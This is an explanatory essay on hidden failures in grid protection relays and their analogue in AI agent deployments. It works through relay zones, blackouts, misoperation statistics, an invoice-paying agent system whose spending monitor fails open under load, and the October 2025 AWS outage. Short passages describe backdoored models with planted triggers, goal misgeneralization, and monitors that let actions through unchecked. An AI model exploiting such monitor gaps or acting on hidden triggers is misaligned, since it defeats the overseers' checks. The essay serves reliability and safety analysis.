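# Hidden failures in AI agent deployments and lessons from grid protection

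## How power grids protect themselves and what an AI agent deployment contains

In power engineering, a hidden failure is a defect in protective equipment that has no observable effect until the equipment has to respond to another disturbance. Engineers in the United States developed the idea in the 1990s from reports of past blackouts. In a common sequence, a short circuit took out one line, a defective device nearby then disconnected a second line that had no fault, and the disturbance spread.

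AI agents are language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Like power grids, they have safeguards that are idle most of the time, such as blocking rules and backups. Applying the grid research to agents has been proposed but is not yet an established method, and judging the proposal requires some knowledge of both systems.

### Faults, relays and breakers

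A transmission grid is a mesh of high-voltage lines that meet at substations and connect power stations to the places that use the power. A fault is an event such as a short circuit or a broken wire. Short circuits are the urgent kind, because the current can rise to many times its normal value and wreck equipment within seconds.

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency. When the readings match those of a fault, it signals a circuit breaker, a powered switch that can interrupt the current. The breaker opens, cutting off the current in the line, and engineers say that the line has tripped. The relay also depends on the other parts of the protection system, which Gao, Thorp and Hou (2012) list in *Case Studies* as the sensors that supply the readings, the communication channels, the station's power supply and the wiring to the breaker.

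The most common relay on transmission lines is the impedance relay, which divides voltage by current (Z = V/I). A short circuit pulls the voltage down and drives the current up, so Z drops. Since every kilometre of conductor adds a roughly fixed amount of impedance, the value also shows how far away the fault lies. The relay trips the line when Z falls inside a limit called its reach. Engineers usually give each end of a line several reaches, or zones, and a 2009 notice in the Federal Register (2009) describes the typical settings:

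- Zone 1 covers 80% of the line and acts without deliberate delay. The 20% margin allows for measurement error, so that the relay does not trip for a fault on the next line.
- Zone 2 covers 125% of the line's length, which takes in its far end and part of the next line. It waits briefly, to let the next line's own zone 1 act first.
- Zone 3 covers the whole line and more than the full length of the longest line beyond it. It waits longer still.

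Zone 1 is primary protection and the other two are backup. Suppose line A runs from a power station to a substation, and line B runs from there to a town. A tree falls on line B, and the breaker at the substation end jams. The zone 3 relay on line A still measures a fault within its reach when its delay runs out, so it trips line A. This disconnects a healthy line to stop power from reaching the fault from that side. Because the zones overlap, a fault on one line is within reach of relays on several others, and the scheme relies on settings and timers to prevent most of them from tripping.

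### Where the power goes when a line trips

Opening a breaker removes a path for the power but doesn't reduce the demand. The current immediately divides among the remaining paths, and their impedances, rather than an operator, determine how much each one carries. Suppose three identical parallel lines each carry 300 megawatts (MW) and are each rated for 500. If one trips, the other two carry 450 MW each. If a second trips, the last line has to carry 900 MW, nearly twice its rating, so it heats up, sags, and trips as well.

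A similar event happened in southern Idaho in 1995. A fault on one line led a relay to wrongly trip a parallel line, a third parallel line then tripped on overload, and utilities had to cut off several gigawatts of demand. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) attributes the event to a hidden failure.

The shift can also reach far beyond the neighbouring lines. Some lines are bridges, the only link between two parts of the network. When a bridge trips, the flow changes on every remaining line, according to *Failure Localization in Power Systems via Tree Partitions*.

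### Dependability and security (relay sense)

A relay can fail by missing a fault or by tripping without one. Dependability is the likelihood that a safeguard acts when it should. Security, in the relay sense rather than the computing sense, is the likelihood that it does not act when it should not. Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, describe the choice between them as an "age-old battle" over how sensitively to set a relay.

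The zone 3 reach of a single relay shows the conflict. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line, with about 200,000 volts between each conductor and the ground, is rated at 1,000 amperes. At full load, the relay measures 200,000 / 1,000 = 200 ohms. If the most distant fault it has to cover would measure 120 ohms, the engineer sets the reach just above 120, which makes the relay dependable.

Now suppose several other lines have tripped. This one carries 1,500 amperes, and the voltage has sagged to 85% of normal. The relay measures 170,000 / 1,500 = 113 ohms. That is inside its reach, so it trips a line that has no fault, just when the grid can least spare it. Shortening the reach to 100 ohms cures this, but the relay then misses any fault between 100 and 120 ohms. With this one threshold there is no value that covers the distant fault and also ignores the heavy load. (Real impedance relays use the phase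 angle between voltage and current as well, which eases the conflict without ending it.)

This setting was decisive in the blackout of August 14, 2003, which began in Ohio and affected an area of some 50 million people. The joint US-Canadian investigation found that zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays set like them, tripped fourteen lines. The relays were responding to overloads, not faults. Several zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200% beyond their own lines with no deliberate delay. The relays operated according to their settings, as the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) noted in its *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), so none of this required a broken relay.

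The standard the regulator approved in that order moves the balance toward security (relay sense). Under its basic option, a relay must not trip a line at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, and owners check this at 85% of normal voltage. Those conditions gave 113 ohms for the line above, so a 120-ohm reach would fail in the simplified calculation. An owner who cannot protect the line properly with a shorter reach has to lower the line's official rating instead, and so loses capacity.

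Relay designers, though, have traditionally favored dependability over security. Thorp and Wang (2001), in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems*, describe this bias across the grid as a whole and regard hidden failures as its natural result. The bias makes sense for a single line, since a missed fault can destroy a transformer, while a needless trip on a quiet day does little harm because other lines take up the load. When the grid is under stress, the needless trip becomes the more harmful mistake. Bae and Thorp, in *Detecting and Improving the Vulnerable Links in the Power Network*, found this pattern in five major disturbances in the western United States, where the first trip could be correct and a series of unnecessary ones then spread the disturbance. Meyur (2022), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, cites more recent industry figures consistent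 with this bias, in which unnecessary trips are more likely than failures to trip.

### The N-1 criterion

A single needless trip usually does little harm because planners build in spare capacity. The N-1 criterion requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. Planners check this by simulating the loss of each line, transformer and generator in turn and seeing whether the rest of the grid stays within its limits. The three parallel lines pass because two of them can carry the 900 MW, but they would fail if the criterion required the grid to survive the loss of two lines.

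The rule covers only single losses because of cost. Capitanescu describes this as a trade-off, since a grid that could withstand every combination of failures would be unaffordable and might be impossible to build. The number of cases to check also grows quickly as more simultaneous losses are considered. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

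Leaving out the pairs matters because two losses can be linked, which makes them more likely to happen together. Suppose each of two lines has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both lines fail on one day in a million. But if a defect in the second line's relay trips it wrongly in one out of every hundred faults on the first, that defect alone takes out both lines on one day in 100,000, ten times as often. The grid record suggests that most double losses are linked in this way. Gao and colleagues attribute nearly 70% of them to relay misoperations, in which a relay trips when it shouldn't or fails to trip when it should.

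The other gap is time, because after one loss operators need to rearrange generation before the grid can safely withstand another. In 2003 the backup relays acted so quickly that operators had no chance to try to stop the cascade, in which each failure made the next more likely.

### The parts of an agent deployment

An agent deployment is one or more agents together with their tools, permissions, memory, shared infrastructure and safeguards. For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer customers and pay refunds. Software around the model gives it the shop's instructions, any stored notes and the customer's message. The model writes a request to look up the order. The software checks that the agent is allowed to do this, runs the lookup and returns the result as text. The model uses the result to write its next request, and the loop repeats until the customer has an answer.

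| Part | In the refund example | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces each next step | Every step |
| Instructions | Set out the task and the refund policy | Every step |
| Tools | Look up orders, pay refunds, send messages | Nearly every step |
| Permissions | Cap unapproved refunds at $200 | Check every call, seldom refuse one |
| Memory | Keeps notes on customers between sessions | Most sessions |
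| Other agents | Check stock, arrange returns | Whenever work changes hands |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's actions and can halt it | Reads all the time, seldom halts anything |
| Human approval | An employee confirms refunds above $200 | Large refunds only, and the employee seldom refuses |
| Backup | Copies the order database for later recovery | Copies every night, almost never restores |

Most of the parts that work constantly are in the upper part of the table, and their faults tend to show quickly. If the payment tool breaks, customers complain the same afternoon. Several of the safeguards, however, are only partly in use. The permission rule compares every refund with the limit, but the code that refuses a refund runs only when one exceeds it. Copying the shop's records every night tests the copying, but not whether anyone could restore the records from the copy. Likewise, a relay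 measures continuously, but the contacts that signal the breaker may not move for years.

A month in which a safeguard stops nothing is therefore weak evidence that it works. A monitor that can no longer halt the agent produces the same clean log as one that had nothing to halt. Some safeguards also fail open, meaning they let actions through when they break, so even their failure causes no noticeable interruption. This is an inference from how such systems fit together, not a finding from incident counts.

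The conflict between dependability and security, as those terms are used for relays, applies here too. If the shop lowers the approval limit from $200 to $20, employees see more of the bad refunds, but many good ones also have to wait for approval.

### Where the research came from

The grid research began with a review of the annual disturbance reports of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that recorded major disturbances. Tamronglak (1994) did this review for a Virginia Tech dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures*, and found that relay system failures played a very important part in cascading outages. The most troublesome were those that could stay hidden until an abnormal state of the grid exposed them. Tamronglak then examined each common relay scheme on transmission lines for defects of this kind.

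Arun Phadke at Virginia Tech, James Thorp at Cornell and Stanley Horowitz developed the idea in the same years, partly in an Oak Ridge National Lab report for the US Department of Energy, *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*. They then wrote a journal paper with Tamronglak, *Anatomy of power system blackouts* (Tamronglak et al., 1996), which called protection failures a contributing factor in a large proportion of major blackouts.

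*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (Phadke and Thorp, 1996) reports that protective relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of the major disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 through 1988. Later writers repeat this figure.

Relays can be involved in a disturbance without causing it. Their job is to disconnect equipment, so they would be involved in most large disturbances even if every one of them worked perfectly. The percentage does not separate correct trips from wrong ones, and it does not show how many of the disturbances would have stayed small with better relays. Relays also did not start most of the disturbances. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (Elizondo de la Garza, 2000), which also draws on NERC reports, describes disturbances that began with a single natural event and that relay misoperations then made worse. Barnes and colleagues point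 out that natural disasters remain the main cause of power outages.

Meyur repeats the 1996 claim in a slightly stronger form, saying that relay *failures* contributed to more than 70% of major disturbances. Thorp and Wang name six major US blackouts between 1965 and 1998 that involved incorrect relay operations. Six notable cases are not enough to establish a rate, but they show that equipment meant to contain disturbances has repeatedly helped spread them.

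## What makes a relay failure hidden

A hidden failure is a defect that has no observable effect in normal operation but causes a wrong or missing action when another event exposes it. Phadke (2004) explains in *Hidden failures in electric power systems* that it escapes detection because it causes no discernible change in the state of the network. Operators watch voltages, currents and breaker positions, which look the same with or without the defect.

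The definition has three parts that are easy to confuse. The defect is a condition of the equipment and can last for years. The exposure is an event, usually a fault on other equipment, that requires the defective part to work. The wrong action, usually tripping a healthy line, follows within a fraction of a second.

Some failures have no hidden stage. If a short circuit in a relay's output immediately sends a trip signal, the line goes out and the owner starts looking for the cause the same day. This may be expensive, but the defect can't stay undetected until the grid is under stress.

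A hidden failure is a condition that may or may not ever lead to a misoperation, which is an event, though Barnes and colleagues treat the two terms as mostly synonymous. Misoperations include late trips as well as missing and unnecessary ones, according to the *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, the body that oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States. Most of the research on hidden failures concerns unnecessary trips, but a relay that cannot trip at all also has a hidden failure.

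### A delay timer stuck closed

Line A runs from a power station to a substation, and line B continues from there to a town. The zone 3 relay at the power station end of line A is backup for line B. In an older electromechanical relay, the trip signal has to pass through two contacts in series. When the measured impedance falls inside the zone 3 reach, the first contact closes and a timer starts. The timer closes the second contact after, say, one second.

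Now suppose that the timer's contact has stuck in the closed position.

1. On an ordinary day the impedance is far outside the reach. The first contact stays open, no signal passes, and the relay looks healthy.
2. A fault occurs on line A. The relay trips the line at once, which is the right result, so the defect remains hidden.
3. A tree falls on line B. That line's own relay detects the fault and orders its breaker to open, which takes about a tenth of a second in all. In the meantime the first contact in the relay on line A has closed. The second was closed already, so line A trips too.

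Because the timer was faulty, one fallen tree has taken out two lines. With a working timer, line B's breaker would have cleared the fault with 0.9 seconds to spare. The impedance measured on line A would then have risen, opening the first contact and resetting the timer.

A timer stuck open produces the opposite error. The relay never provides backup, but this matters only if line B has a fault and its breaker also jams. The defect could therefore go unnoticed through many faults on line B.

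### A channel that is silent until needed

Zone 1 covers only 80% of a line, so when a fault is near one end, the relay at the other end has to wait for its zone 2 timer before it trips. To avoid the wait, engineers connect the two relays with a communication channel. Each relay can then use the other's reading to tell whether a fault is on the line between them or beyond it.

In a blocking scheme, each relay is ready to trip for any fault ahead of it, including some beyond the far end of the line. Each also has a detector for faults behind it. If the relay at the substation detects a fault behind it, on line B, it sends a blocking signal to the relay at the power station, which then does not trip. For a fault on line A, neither relay detects a fault behind it, so neither sends a signal and both trip.

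The channel therefore carries no signal until a fault occurs nearby, so until then a broken channel looks the same as a working one. Faults on line A still clear correctly, because clearing them requires no signal. But when a fault occurs on line B, the blocking signal does not arrive, and the relay at the power station trips a healthy line.

In an unblocking scheme, each relay sends a continuous tone that means "block" and changes its frequency only when it detects a fault in the direction of the line. If the channel breaks, the tone stops, and the receiver can raise an alarm immediately, without waiting for a fault on the grid. The scheme still has other hidden failures. Barnes and colleagues mention a receiver that constantly reports the unblocking frequency and a fault detector that is permanently on.

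Engineers still use blocking schemes because the signal often travels along the conductors of the protected line, where a fault can weaken it or cut it off. A blocking scheme needs no signal to trip, so it still works in that case. This makes it the dependable choice, but it can have a defect that nobody can observe from the channel's normal behavior.

Utilities have seen this drawback in practice. In NERC's *Initiatives to Address and Reduce Misoperations* (2018), one utility that studied five years of its own misoperations traced a significant percentage to blocking schemes. Wernette, an engineer at the Midwest Reliability Organization, another regional body, reports in *MRO Publishes Updated White Papers on Protection System Misoperations* that, in the organization's data, misoperations of blocking and overcurrent schemes often accompany faults elsewhere, and that these are more likely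 to cause multiple outages than misoperations without a fault.

### The region of vulnerability

A hidden failure's region of vulnerability is the part of the system where a disturbance can expose it. For example, a fault 500 kilometres away will not expose the stuck timer on line A. For a relay that measures impedance, engineers can calculate the region from the relay's reach.

Suppose line A is 100 km long. From the substation at its far end, line B runs 60 km to the town and line C runs 120 km to a steelworks. Line D continues from the town for another 160 km. Because impedance grows with distance, the reach of the relay at the power station can be given in kilometres. Zone 2 reaches 125 km, and zone 3 reaches 240 km to cover all of line C with some margin.

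| Timer stuck closed | Faults that expose it | Length of line exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Zone 2 | First 25 km of B, first 25 km of C | 50 km |
| Zone 3 | All of B, all of C, first 80 km of D | 260 km |

Faults on line A are missing from the table because the trip would be correct. Lines that leave the power station in other directions are missing too, since this relay responds only to faults ahead of it. (The distances are approximate. On a real grid, current that enters at the substation from other sources makes faults beyond it appear farther away.)

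If there is one fault a year for every 100 km of line, faults will expose the zone 3 defect 2.6 times a year on average and the zone 2 defect once every two years. A defect with a larger region does more damage but is also exposed sooner. A defect with a small region can remain hidden while the staff and equipment around it are replaced several times, and by then the grid may be carrying much more power than when the defect arose.

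The region of vulnerability is usually confined to adjacent lines and substations, according to Barnes and colleagues, so anyone simulating blackouts needs to consider only a few relays after each fault. Location isn't always enough, though, because a relay with too long a reach may trip under heavy load when there is no fault anywhere. Elizondo de la Garza introduced the term "condition of vulnerability" for some schemes, along with the term "area of consequence". A later dissertation, *A Methodology to Assess and Rank the Effects of Hidden Failures* (Elizondo, 2003), bases its ranking on regions of vulnerability and an index of severity.

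### Where the defects come from

Elizondo de la Garza catalogued 33 modes of hidden failure in the protection of generators, transformers, substations and lines. The causes fall into a few groups. The examples below come from Barnes and colleagues and from ReliabilityFirst, except for the reach example, which is the zone 3 problem described earlier.

| Cause | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
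| Hardware | A short circuit in the coil that keeps a transformer's relay from overreacting | Heavy load, a fault elsewhere, or switching the transformer on |
| Wiring | A short circuit in the wires that report a breaker's position, so the breaker appears to have jammed | A fault that the breaker in fact clears |
| Settings | A reach that is too long | Heavy load at low voltage |
| Design | Protection for voltage-support equipment that takes no account of switching at the substation | Routine switching |
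| Maintenance | A test switch left open, or settings loaded into the wrong relay | The next fault that needs the relay |

Another maintenance error disables the blocking scheme's signal channel. Technicians can ground the signal equipment on a line to work on it safely, and ReliabilityFirst lists grounds left in place among the mistakes it finds. If the ground is still connected when the line goes back into service, everything appears normal, but the channel is dead and the scheme will trip for a fault outside the line it protects.

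The industry calls such mistakes "as-left" errors, after the condition in which the crew left the equipment. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that maintenance becomes the main source of hidden failures, because a technician may not restore the original settings. Recent counts do not support this, at least for defects that have been discovered. As-left errors caused 9% of North American misoperations in 2024 and incorrect settings caused 26%, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). As-left errors can still be serious. The misoperation with the highest risk score in ReliabilityFirst's region that year was an as-left error that prevented a generator from tripping during a fault. Maintenance is also the only way to find some defects, so avoiding it would not solve the problem.

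A fair number of defects stay hidden even after they cause a wrong trip and it is recorded. In ReliabilityFirst's region, 17% of misoperations fall under "unknown" or "other". The organization considers the unknown ones likely to recur, because nobody found the problem.

### What digital relays can and cannot check

Most of the mechanisms above were first described for electromechanical relays. A digital relay runs the same logic in software, so it has no mechanical timer to stick and no separate coil to short. It can also test itself and, with suitable monitoring, flag a missing voltage signal, an unblocking tone that never stops, or a current sensor with its wires reversed.

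Barnes and colleagues describe three gaps in relay self-testing. Self-tests do not fully cover the circuits that bring measurements in or the contacts that send the trip signal out, and some failed sensors give plausible readings. For example, a current sensor on a transformer's neutral connection should read close to zero when the grid is balanced, but a shorted sensor also reads close to zero.

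The last gap, and the most important in practice, is that a relay cannot check whether its settings are right. Its self-test can confirm that the stored reach is 240 km, but the correct reach depends on the lengths of the neighboring lines and the load the line may have to carry, and that information is in an engineer's study. If an error in the study leads to a wrong setting, the relay will still pass its self-test.

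*Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021) found that digital relays accounted for more than 58% of reported misoperations, and that incorrect settings were the leading cause. Replacing the hardware has therefore not removed the problem, although the 58% figure does not show that digital relays are worse than older ones, since it depends on how many of each are in service. *Risk Assessment of Power System Catastrophic Failures* (Qiu, 2003) had already extended the idea of a hidden failure to protection system software.

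### Three blackouts

The blackout of November 9, 1965 left about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario without power. Sticht reports that federal investigators traced its start to a faulty relay setting. The relay tripped a 230-kilovolt line in Ontario that was carrying ordinary load, and the remaining lines then overloaded. The setting had caused no trouble until the load rose high enough to reach it.

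The western disturbances of 1996 are the clearest example of a hidden relay failure. On July 2, a 345-kilovolt line carrying power out of Wyoming arced to a tree and tripped correctly. A relay then tripped the parallel line, which had no fault, and the loss of both lines led to outages across the western states. The same two lines tripped in the same way the next day.

The blackout of August 14, 2003 is harder to classify. The backup relays that responded to overloads were following their settings, though Sticht says such trips would often be called misoperations. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2020) uses the term "hidden failures" for an earlier stage, to explain why the 1965 and 2003 cascades both began on lines loaded below their official ratings. In Ohio in 2003, the first of these high-voltage lines had sagged into overgrown trees. This is a loose use of the term, because the relays on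 those lines correctly tripped for real faults.

### Whether a bad setting counts as a defect

Definitions differ on whether a wrong setting counts as a hidden failure. Phadke describes hidden failures as occurring at random, which fits a contact that sticks but not a setting that an engineer chose. Barnes and colleagues include any relay that is "misconfigured or faulty".

If the engineer calculated 240 km and the technician typed 420, the relay clearly has a defect, even though every component works. The same is true if the engineer used the wrong line length. In 1965 the relay's setting was too low for the load the line had to carry, and comparing the two numbers would have revealed the defect.

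It is more useful to call a setting defective because it fails a requirement that someone could have checked beforehand than because it turned out badly, since nobody can look for a bad outcome in advance. The long reach settings that tripped healthy lines at the worst moment in 2003 largely followed the practice of the time, and by this test they were borderline. They became clear defects once the 2010 standard required relays to tolerate a stated overload at reduced voltage.

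Leaving out settings would exclude the largest category of misoperations in the current North American data, as well as the relay that started the 1965 blackout.

### How often protection misoperates

Owners of transmission equipment in North America have to report misoperations, and regulators divide the number of misoperations by the total number of protection system operations. The annual counts below are from NERC. The quarterly counts are from WECC, the western regional body, in its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q3 2025* and *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026).

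| Area | Period | Misoperations | Operations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2020 | 1,170 | 18,296 | 6.4% |
| North America | 2024 | 1,085 | 19,370 | 5.6% |
| Northeast | 2023 | 145 | 1,752 | 8.3% |
| Northeast | 2024 | 191 | 1,559 | 12.3% |
| Western interconnection | 2024 | 213 | 4,698 | 4.5% |
| Western interconnection | July–September 2025 | 41 | 1,208 | 3.4% |
| Western interconnection | October–December 2025 | 53 | 1,223 | 4.3% |

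Barnes and colleagues used an older estimate of the misoperation rate, 10%, which is nearly twice the 2024 rate for the continent. In Texas the rate rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*. NERC released its next annual report in June 2026, but the summary by the American Public Power Association (2026) doesn't include a misoperation rate.

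Fewer faults are good for a grid, but they make its misoperation rate look worse because the number of operations is the denominator. In the Northeast, misoperations rose by about a third in 2024, partly because of flooding and partly because some equipment misoperated again before its owner had fixed it. Operations fell the same year, probably in part because of milder conditions and better tree trimming. If operations had stayed at the previous year's level, the rate would have been 10.9% instead of 12.3%.

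The hidden-failure probability, p, is the chance that an exposed component acts wrongly, and none of these rates measures it. Suppose 1,000 faults occur, and in each one, one protection system should trip and four neighbors should not. If the protection systems all trip correctly and 50 neighbors trip wrongly, the records show 50 misoperations in 1,050 operations, or 4.8%. But each fault exposed four neighbors, so p is 50 in 4,000, or 1.25%. The records leave out the 3,950 times a neighbor correctly did not trip.

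The numerator is also a poor measure of hidden failures. In the data Sticht examined, roughly half of the unnecessary trips happened during a fault. Some of the rest probably came from hidden defects exposed by load or switching, while others may have come from parts that broke and tripped the line immediately, with no hidden stage. The data also leave out defects that no event has exposed yet.

The rates also indicate little about severity. Six of the 53 western misoperations in late 2025 were failures to trip or slow trips, which WECC considers worse than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system longer. WECC still rated the quarter's misoperation rate as favorable. The region also had a major disturbance that quarter, in which two events each took out 18 pieces of transmission equipment, apparently more than any event in the previous decade. The dashboard does not indicate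 whether relays contributed.

Misoperations are far more common in large events than in routine ones. NERC analyzed 60 transmission events in 2024 that were serious enough to meet its reporting criteria, and 34 of them (57%) involved a misoperation, compared with 5.6% of operations overall. Part of that gap is a selection effect, since a fault that trips one line correctly is rarely serious enough to report, while a wrong trip can push it over the threshold. A hidden failure would also be expected to make a fault more serious in this way, so the two explanations can't be separated using these figures alone. Investigating individual cases might help separate them. NERC (2026) planned to publish the first in a series of annual reports by the end of the year, examining misoperations in depth for protection engineers without scoring performance.

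## What counts as a hidden failure in an agent deployment

Adapting the relay definition to AI agents gives a four-part test. An incident involves a hidden failure if:

1. the defect existed before the incident began,
2. normal operation did not show it,
3. a separate event exposed it, and
4. a wrong action followed, or a necessary one did not happen.

A hidden failure is a defect that goes unnoticed until a separate event exposes it. An update that breaks a payment tool and immediately stops all payments doesn't count, because everyone notices the defect right away. An agent that misreads one invoice in 500, regardless of the day or the invoice, doesn't count either, because its errors appear in ordinary use.

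As with relays, a defect counts as a hidden failure even before anything has exposed it. The open questions are which event would expose it and what would go wrong.

### A slow monitor on a busy day

Suppose a company uses three agents to handle its bills. The first reads each invoice and records the supplier, account and amount. The second pays the bill, and the third checks the payment against the first agent's record. A separate program, the spending monitor, compares every payment with the supplier's earlier bills and blocks any that differ greatly from them. If the monitor does not respond within two seconds, the software lets the payment through, because the company did not want a slow monitor to delay payments.

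The monitor checks one payment at a time and takes 0.4 seconds for each. On an ordinary day a payment arrives every ten seconds, so the monitor always finishes in time. If the first agent misreads $1,250 as $125,000, the third agent finds nothing wrong because the payment matches the record, but the monitor refuses the payment. The logs therefore show a safeguard that catches mistakes. The monitor would also catch a false invoice submitted as a test on a quiet day.

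On the last day of the quarter, 600 invoices arrive together and the second agent submits four payments a second. The monitor can check only 2.5 a second, so a queue forms. Payment number n arrives 0.25(n − 1) seconds after the first, and the monitor finishes checking it at 0.4n seconds. The time from request to answer is therefore:

0.4n − 0.25(n − 1) = 0.15n + 0.25 seconds

The wait passes two seconds at the twelfth payment, so the monitor checks only the first 11 in time and the other 589 go out unchecked. This assumes that the monitor keeps working through requests that have timed out, as a simple queue would. If the first agent misreads one invoice in 500, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the 589 unchecked payments is wrong.

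There is also a 31% chance that none is. In that case the company gets through its busiest day without a loss, and the defect stays hidden unless someone counts the timeouts.

The region of vulnerability here is a level of load, whereas for a relay it was usually a stretch of line. The same difficulty arises as with relay settings, though, because the company chose the two-second rule. Letting payments through favors security, in the relay sense, over dependability, which can be a reasonable choice. The rule is a defect if company policy says that the monitor must check every payment, since anyone could have compared the rule with the policy beforehand. If the company knowingly accepted unchecked payments during a rush, a bad payment is a result of that decision and not a hidden failure.

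### Where the defects are

Defects of this kind can be in the safeguards, in the model's own behavior or in infrastructure that several agents share. The same invoice system could contain all of these:

| Location | Defect | Why ordinary use hides it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | A limit of 10,000 per payment ignores the currency | Every supplier bills in dollars | A bill in Kuwaiti dinars, each worth about three dollars |
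| Backup | Nobody can restore the copied payment records | Nobody has needed them | A disk failure |
| Model | The first agent reads the German "1.250,00" as 1.25 | Every supplier is American | The first German invoice |
| Shared infrastructure | The supplier database falls back on a two-year-old copy | The main copy is available | An outage of the main copy |

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on safeguards, drawn from one small system, a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026 with about 40 scheduled jobs. In eight weeks, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. In one, the program read the instructions for 67 automatic checks from the wrong field, so the checks ran empty code for months and each counted as a pass. In another, a faulty edit broke new validation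 code in eight scripts, and a guard that failed open skipped the validation in all eight.

A backup to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to the disk. The system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as "normal". A failed backup does harm only when someone tries to restore from it, so the failure was latent for most of those 60 days.

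People found roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the system's audit, as it stood before each one, could not have fully caught any of them. These figures describe a single system, and Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build and run the assistant, classified the failures without independent reviewers.

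A defect in the model's behavior can be harder to recognize because there may be no line of code to point to. But the model's weights do not change between updates, so a tendency to misread German numbers is there from the first day. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists several failures of this kind. One is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in use. Another is the backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

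A backdoor meets the first two parts of the test by design. Unlike a stuck relay timer, it can be exposed whenever an attacker chooses, so the frequency of ordinary events is no guide to the risk. Other unsafe behavior may need no attacker, and researchers have tested whether pressure, such as a deadline, is enough to trigger it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents in a similar way. System factors, such as poor training data, make an agent prone to fail. Contextual factors trigger the failure, and cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in understanding or deciding. These correspond roughly to the defect, the exposure and the wrong action, although in this framework a system factor need not be dormant. One of the paper's examples resembles the invoice case: a support agent looks up customers' orders before giving advice,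 but a limit on requests sometimes blocks the lookup, and the agent then gives generic advice.

Shared infrastructure can also supply wrong information without any sign of an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured such faults in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from each other. The responses were well formed and internally consistent, so the error could not be detected from the response alone. In tests with these faults, an unguarded agent gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time.

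Warnings did little to help, as agents still reported the suspect figure in 64.4% of the runs where they received one. Results improved when the software around the agent controlled what happened to a suspect response. At a 25% fault rate, that software answered 67% of the tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 24.6% without a guard. It still could not detect faults that passed all its checks.

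### The AWS outage of October 2025

One of the clearest documented hidden failures in software involved no AI agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage that many other online services depend on. On October 19, 2025, its DynamoDB database in northern Virginia became unreachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a latent race condition, a defect that takes effect only when two processes run in a particular order.

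The defect was in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

1. One Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays.
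2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor finally applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address, overwriting the new one. Its check was long out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. The address was left with no machines behind it.

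The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

All four parts of the test are present. Checking only once, at the start, was always a defect. Enactors normally finish quickly, so the check was still valid when they applied their plans. The unusual delay exposed the defect, and the automation then deleted an address that was in use. AWS runs three Enactors so that it can survive the loss of one, but this collision could not have happened without a second Enactor.

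Engineers restored the DNS entries in about two and a half hours, but the effects lasted until the following afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was down. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the attempts timed out faster than it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this.

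The outage also exposed a gap in a fallback for the AWS Support Center, which was designed to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond successfully. The account system responded with invalid data, so the Support Center did not bypass it, and legitimate customers could not get in. The invoice company's monitor has the opposite gap, since its software handles a wrong payment correctly but not a late answer.

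### What the fault studies counted

Several research groups have catalogued faults in agent systems. Their catalogs help identify what can break, but they were not built to measure hidden failures.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, started with 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 open-source projects and studied a sample of 385 by hand. They arrived at 34 types of fault in four groups:

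| Group | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Incompatible versions of required software |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | An agent that does not stop when its task is done |
| Context and memory | 67 | Misinterpreted input |
| Tools and integration | 62 | A malformed request to a tool |

The published counts add up to 370, not 385. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch between the form of data one component produced and the form another expected.

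Many of these faults were obvious at once. Software that would not install or build accounted for about a sixth of the recorded symptoms, while abnormal agent behavior, which often comes without a crash, accounted for 6.8%. But 47 of the faults were in failure handling, including code that suppressed error messages, and such a defect can hide others. The sample came from problems that developers had already noticed and closed, so, like the misoperation records for relays, it leaves out every defect that was still dormant.

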